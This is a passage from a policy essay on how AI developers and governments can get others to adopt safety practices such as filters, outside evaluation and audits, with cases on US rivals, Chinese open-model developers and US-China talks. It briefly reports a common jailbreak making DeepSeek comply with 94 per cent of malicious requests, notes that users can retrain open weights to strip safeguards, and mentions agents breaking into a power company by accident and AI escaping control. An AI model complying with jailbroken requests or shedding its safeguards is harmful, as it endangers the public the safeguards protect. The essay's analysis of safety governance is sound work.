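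The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the others. Anthropic published its research on filters in February 2025, three months before using them in Opus 4, so OpenAI had time to learn from it before July. But the companies also had a common reason to act, because their models were becoming capable enough to worry biologists at about the same time, and OpenAI's own framework already called for safeguards when that happened. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement, which a company can't get by copying a rival's announcement.

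Anthropic's claim would be stronger if OpenAI's engineers said that the published research had changed their design, or if documents from early 2025 showed that OpenAI had planned weaker safeguards until Anthropic demonstrated that filters were affordable. If xAI's staff worked on biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 because of a European legal duty or a customer's complaint, Anthropic's example would have had little to do with the improvement, even if xAI's filters came from Anthropic's research.

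## Choosing the mechanism that suits the actor

A leader that knows why a follower has not adopted a practice still has to find a mechanism it can use, and the one most likely to work may be available only to another actor. Each cell in this table gives the condition an actor has to meet and the most likely way the attempt will fail.

| Actor | Inducement | Reconstruction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
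| A leading developer | Yes, if the follower needs its model, tools or business. Likeliest failure: a rival offers the same without conditions. | Only by buying the follower. Likeliest failure: the best researchers leave. | Yes, if it publishes its evidence and follows the practice itself. Likeliest failure: followers suspect it of protecting its position. |
| A group of developers | Yes, if membership is valuable and competition law allows the terms. Likeliest failure: a capable developer stays outside. | Only over members that have agreed to obey a common body. Likeliest failure: a member leaves when the body rules against it. | Yes, if their specialists can compare results in private. Likeliest failure: members endorse only what they already do. |
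| The government of the follower's country | Yes, if it has laws, contracts or money to use and keeps its word. Likeliest failure: the penalty is too small, or officials hesitate to impose it. | Yes, if the law allows it and qualified people can run the new body. Likeliest failure: the body stops asking hard questions. | Yes, if its experts know things the follower doesn't. Likeliest failure: the follower hears a threat and tells officials what they want to hear. |
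| A foreign government with a large market or scarce inputs | Yes, if the follower can't easily do without them. Likeliest failure: the follower makes a separate version or finds another supplier. | Only where the follower needs its approval, for example for a merger. Likeliest failure: the follower gives up the merger. | Yes, through scientists the follower respects. Likeliest failure: the follower sees an attempt to hold it back. |
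| A smaller foreign government | Rarely alone, but it can join a larger bloc's rules. Likeliest failure: the follower leaves the country. | No, except over a local office. Likeliest failure: the follower closes the office. | Yes, if the follower and its rivals both trust its testers. Likeliest failure: the follower listens and changes nothing. |

Only the government of the follower's country can use all three mechanisms fully, but it may not know enough to use them well. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government could therefore have the authority to create a safety committee but struggle to find qualified members. A leading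 developer has the expertise but lacks that authority, so the two often do better when the developer supplies a method that works and the government makes others use it.

A smaller government may have less leverage than the developer. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing, data or models during a dispute over regulation. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about countries with technical skill and ties to both Washington and Beijing, such as South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran argues that the two powers can't credibly check each other's AI, so a country that both trust could certify models or audit developers for them. Tran explains how such a country might gain influence, but doesn't show that one has changed any developer's practices.

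### Matching the mechanism to the reason

When cost keeps an actor from adopting a safety practice, the natural response is to offer an inducement. If the actor is worried about losing ground to rivals, the inducement has to reach the rivals too, through a common rule or a promise that each side can check. Otherwise, the leader has to keep paying one follower to run tests that its competitors skip, which is expensive.

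A follower who is unconvinced needs persuasion, preferably from someone who doesn't stand to gain. A lack of skill or tools is the easiest obstacle to remove, because the leader can supply them. Supplying them is a form of inducement, since it makes safety practices easier to adopt, but it requires no pressure. Threatening a follower who lacks skill or tools would only encourage it to publish bad tests.

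Governance is the hardest obstacle for most leaders, because overcoming it requires reconstruction, which few of them have the authority to carry out. They can still give people inside the follower more influence. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy a model until the developer's head of safety has signed a statement about how the company tested it. The sales department would then need that signature, although an executive who can dismiss the head of safety could probably still get it.

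### Putting the mechanisms in order

Persuasion often works best when it comes before a law. The first developers to try a practice find out what it costs and which parts are useless, so legislators can then require a version that works. Early adopters also gain a reason to support a law they might have fought before they adopted the practice. Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on testing and loses another $20 million in business to rivals that launch sooner because they don't test. A law that makes everyone test adds nothing to the $60 million and could save the developer the $20 million.

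While a government waits for persuasion to work, the least willing developers continue to release untested models. A government has less reason to try persuasion first if it already knows the practice works, or if one careless release could cause the danger it faces.

Ikenberry and Kupchan's theory favours inducement followed by persuasion. The leader should start persuading while the reward is still in place, because the follower is then running the tests and has its own results to discuss. Suppose testing costs $60 million a year, the follower thinks it is worth only $20 million, and a reward covers the difference. After two years, the follower has trained staff and written software, which cuts the cost to $35 million, and its results have convinced it that testing is worth $40 million. It now keeps testing without the reward. It would have stopped if only the cost or only its view of testing's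 value had changed.

A leader whose leverage will soon run out can use it to get a lasting institution. Delaware and California could each oppose OpenAI's restructuring only once, and they used that chance to get a committee that can stop later releases. If they had instead asked OpenAI to delay one model, they would have had no leverage left when the next one arrived. The officials combined two mechanisms by offering approval, an inducement, in exchange for a change in who makes decisions.

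An institution such as a safety committee is more likely to last if some people in the company want it. The officials who prepared candidate countries to join the European Union had jobs that depended on EU law, and they kept applying it after their countries joined. A safety committee similarly needs employees who expect to report to it, and persuasion can help find them before the committee first meets.

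### When one mechanism undermines another

Threats make listeners defensive, and Checkel expected persuasion to work better when the speaker makes no demands. A follower's scientists can't easily admit doubts about their own model to someone who may fine the company for what they say. A government can reduce this problem by having its technical experts discuss test results in confidence, while a different office decides on penalties and learns only what the law requires the developer to report.

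A penalty can also reduce the evidence available for persuasion. A developer that is penalised for every dangerous capability it finds has a reason to look less carefully. The leader should penalise skipped tests, concealed results and releases made despite a bad result, but not the discovery of a dangerous capability.

Argument can also weaken a threat. A leader that has spent months explaining how a careless release could cause a catastrophe will struggle to convince anyone that it would withhold safety tools from a careless rival. It should offer those tools freely and use as leverage business that the follower wants but that doesn't protect the public.

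Reconstruction can make the rest of the company less careful. Once a committee can stop a release, a product manager may decide that danger is the committee's responsibility and stop raising concerns. If the committee sees only what managers send it, it would then know less than the managers used to. This is a reason to keep persuading engineers after the committee exists, and to let them approach it directly.

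### A leading developer and a rival that refuses outside evaluation

Suppose a leading American developer has accepted embedded evaluators and a domestic rival with a comparable model refuses to do the same. The rival doesn't need the leader's model, and the leader can't buy the rival or fine it. The leader can still try to persuade the rival, offer it the few things it can, or seek help from someone with more power.

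The leader can learn more by answering the rival's objections one at a time than by repeating the case for evaluation. If the rival fears leaks, the leader can point to the terms OpenAI accepted from Apollo Research, which let a company remove secrets from a report but not unwelcome findings. It can also suggest an evaluator that has never worked for the leader. If the rival fears delay, evaluators could start during training, so few questions remain at launch. If the rival doubts that evaluators would find anything, the leader could ask an independent group to test the rival's public models and send the rival the results privately, with a date for publication.

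Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the real obstacle is leaks, 20 per cent that it is delay, 15 per cent that it is doubt, and 25 per cent that the managers don't want outsiders to see how they make decisions. If each offer removes only its own obstacle, the three together have a 75 per cent chance of success and might take three months. A law would also apply to unwilling managers, but it might take two years and have an even chance of passing.

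The leader should start with the offers because they are quick, but it should also support the law from the outset because it may well need one. Illinois already requires outside evaluation, so other states can copy its law. If the rival refuses the offers, its refusal would also give legislators an example of what voluntary arrangements leave out.

The leader can add a conditional promise, such as giving its own evaluators access to models it uses only internally if the rival admits evaluators on the same terms. Because of competition law, it should limit these talks to evaluation methods and not join other developers in denying the rival anything. Large customers have more freedom. A bank that asks all its suppliers for an outside evaluator's report puts equal pressure on the leader and the rival, so the demand looks less like a trick.

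### The US government and a developer that delays its audit

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. If one of them still has no auditor two months after the deadline, arguing for audits again would waste time, because the company has already accepted the practice in public.

Officials should first check whether the other signatories are also late. If most are, qualified auditors are probably scarce, and the government can help by lending specialists or by agreeing on what the first audit must cover. If only one company is late, officials can ask which auditors it approached and what it offered them, to find out whether negotiations failed over an issue such as secrecy or the company never contacted an auditor.

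If the company is stalling, the government can use its own purchasing as a suitable inducement. Suppose an audit would cost the company $4 million a month, including the cost of delayed launches, and federal contracts earn it a profit of $5 million a month. If the government suspends those contracts until the company hires an auditor, the company loses more by stalling than it saves. But if the company thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that officials would carry out the suspension, its expected loss from stalling is $2.5 million a month, which is less than the cost of the audit, so it is better off waiting.

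An administration that says it prefers cooperation to regulation will have trouble making that threat believable. It could announce the rule in advance, apply it to every signatory and have it take effect automatically. Equal treatment matters more after the dispute with Anthropic, because developers that saw the government punish a rival for its safety limits may suspect that any new condition is political. Labelling the company a supply chain risk would be a poor choice because it would frighten developers that had done nothing wrong.

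The company might then hire a weak auditor on the last day. To get a useful audit, the government has to specify the work. It could require the auditor to test monitoring during a live training run and to send its report to the board committee and a federal agency at the same time, so that managers couldn't hold it back. Such requirements move the government from inducement to reconstruction, and it needs a law to make them outlast the current administration. A state attorney general could act sooner if the company had told customers that an auditor was already in place.

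### What Chinese developers have promised

The third case involves a Western government and a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. Chinese companies have made more safety promises than many outsiders realise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do.

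The promises have produced little that outsiders can check. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had still not published a frontier safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from a research institute and does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article reposted by the Geneva security institute GCSP, the framework requires developers to test for extreme risks before release.

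China's binding rules mostly govern what models say. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes 2023 measures that require any model offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. A safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry includes a category for politically sensitive topics, such as territorial sovereignty. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 lists threats to "ideological safety" among its risks. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China and the United States share some aims, such as stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. But a company could satisfy most of the rules they describe without finding out whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

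Anyone can test an openly released model, so outsiders have some evidence of what happens in practice. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model, which then complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek's adoption was therefore weak in practice nine months after it signed the commitments, though it has released newer models since.

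### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi formalized the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

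EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The attack on Hugging Face shows the channel's purpose. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, the US government would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in.

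Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific.

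An earlier remark by Bessent is more relevant to a leader interested in testing. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. UDN reported that officials would hold the second round of talks on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published the results.

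### Whether China will see safety demands as containment

Chinese officials have long described American chip controls as an attempt to contain their country, and US actions in the autumn of 2026 gave them little reason to change their minds. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. When the US government published its tests of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary presented them as proof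 that American AI dominated.

A Chinese developer that hears all this could reasonably suspect that the next request to delay a release is meant to help its competitors. Chinese proposals on AI governance meet similar suspicion. Wong and Fedasiuk describe them as a way to win markets. China sells data centres, networks and models to other countries, which may adopt Chinese-style rules along with these products for convenience. American companies would then have to censor their models, build a separate version or leave those markets.

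GCSP's article argues that the rivalry leaves room for narrow agreements. According to the article, governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. It also reports that they are converging on tests before release, rapid reporting of serious incidents, and a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations for the models that need most scrutiny. Aviation and nuclear safety also began with limited, practical measures.

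Shared fear is a good reason to expect some agreement, because a pathogen made with a Chinese model could kill people in both countries. But the article counts draft bills and voluntary frameworks as evidence of convergence, and companies can ignore a voluntary framework. The proposed threshold could also miss Chinese models, since the few models that Epoch AI counted above 10²⁶ operations were all American. By Segal's figures, China had 15 per cent of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters in May 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States, so Chinese developers have had to use computing power more efficiently. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to measure but less likely to exempt their models.

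Both views fit the record so far. The governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this requires a developer to give up a release. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump rejects "globalist regulation", while the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A leader should therefore ask for something small that each government can carry out under its own laws.

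### Choosing for a Chinese developer of open models

Suppose the Western government wants the developer to test each model for biological and cyber capabilities before publishing its weights. It can't restructure a company in China. The likely obstacles include a shortage of chips for testing, fear of losing users to other Chinese developers that release sooner, and domestic rules that reward attention to political content, but an outsider can't tell which matters most.

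Government inducements are weaker than they look. A developer that gives its models away may earn little abroad. If it makes $10 million a year in Europe and testing costs $60 million, it will leave the market rather than pay, and Europeans can still download the model. The United States could offer China chips in return for testing, but this would not change much. The United States has just tightened its chip controls and might cancel the offer, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy.

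Western governments can regulate Western companies that run the model for their customers. A government can require cloud providers and public bodies to use only open models that have passed certain tests. Developers often release models openly to win users, so this requirement gives them some reason to pass the tests. But it doesn't stop an attacker from running the model on private machines. And if a rule applies only to the companies that use a model, its developer may leave safety work to them.

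Persuasion is the best place to start. It should be aimed mainly at Chinese scientists and regulators, because the company's own managers have less freedom to act on it. The Western government can test the published model and send the developer the full results before anyone else sees them, without claims about whose AI is better. The two governments could then agree on a common method for testing biological and cyber risks. Each would test its own country's models and keep its most dangerous test questions secret. Singapore or another country that both trust could host joint exercises, as Tran suggests.

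Only China's regulators could require Chinese developers to test whether a model can help someone build weapons before publishing its weights. They already make developers register models, so they would be adding a step to an existing process. Because a law written in Beijing is unlikely to look like a foreign attempt to contain China, a Western government should accept China presenting the rule as its own idea.

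Holding the dialogue inside the trade negotiations brings in officials with real power, but it also means a quarrel over chips or minerals could stop the safety talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The two sides would do well to agree that the incident channel and the exchanges between testers will continue whatever happens to tariffs.

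### If the leader falls behind or the follower releases its weights

A developer that loses its technical lead can no longer offer access to its model as an inducement. Its tools and test results may still be as good, and some followers may find it easier to accept them from a company that isn't ahead. But they will be more suspicious if it asks everyone to slow down, since it would gain time to catch up. A leader that expects to be overtaken should therefore use its advantage early, to get contracts, common standards or laws that will still apply after it loses the lead.

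A lead also lets the leader warn followers early about dangerous capabilities. In mid-2026, closed models were still some months ahead of downloadable ones in cyber capabilities. If tests find a dangerous capability in a leading closed model, an open model will probably have it within the year, so the result gives a Chinese regulator time to act. If Chinese developers caught up, Western governments would lose this kind of evidence and have to rely on China's own tests.

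A government's willingness to use its power over companies in its territory may depend on who has the best model, even though the power itself does not. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to discuss AI safety with China. Conversely, a government that thought its companies were falling behind might forgive a late audit.

When a follower plans to release its model's weights, the leader has to act before the release. A company that runs its own model can fix a fault, block an attacker's account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people hold, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. A fine may deter future releases but can't reverse one that has already happened, so inducements should depend on what the developer does before it publishes. For example, if the domestic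 rival in the first case planned an open release, an evaluator who arrived after the launch would be too late to prevent harm.

Open models also need different safety practices. Filters on questions and answers protect a closed model, but anyone can run a copy of an open model without them. The leader should instead ask the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data and to test the model after trying to strip out its safeguards, as an attacker would. The developer could also offer the model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. It would lose some users, but it could find dangerous behavior while it still had the option of keeping the weights private.
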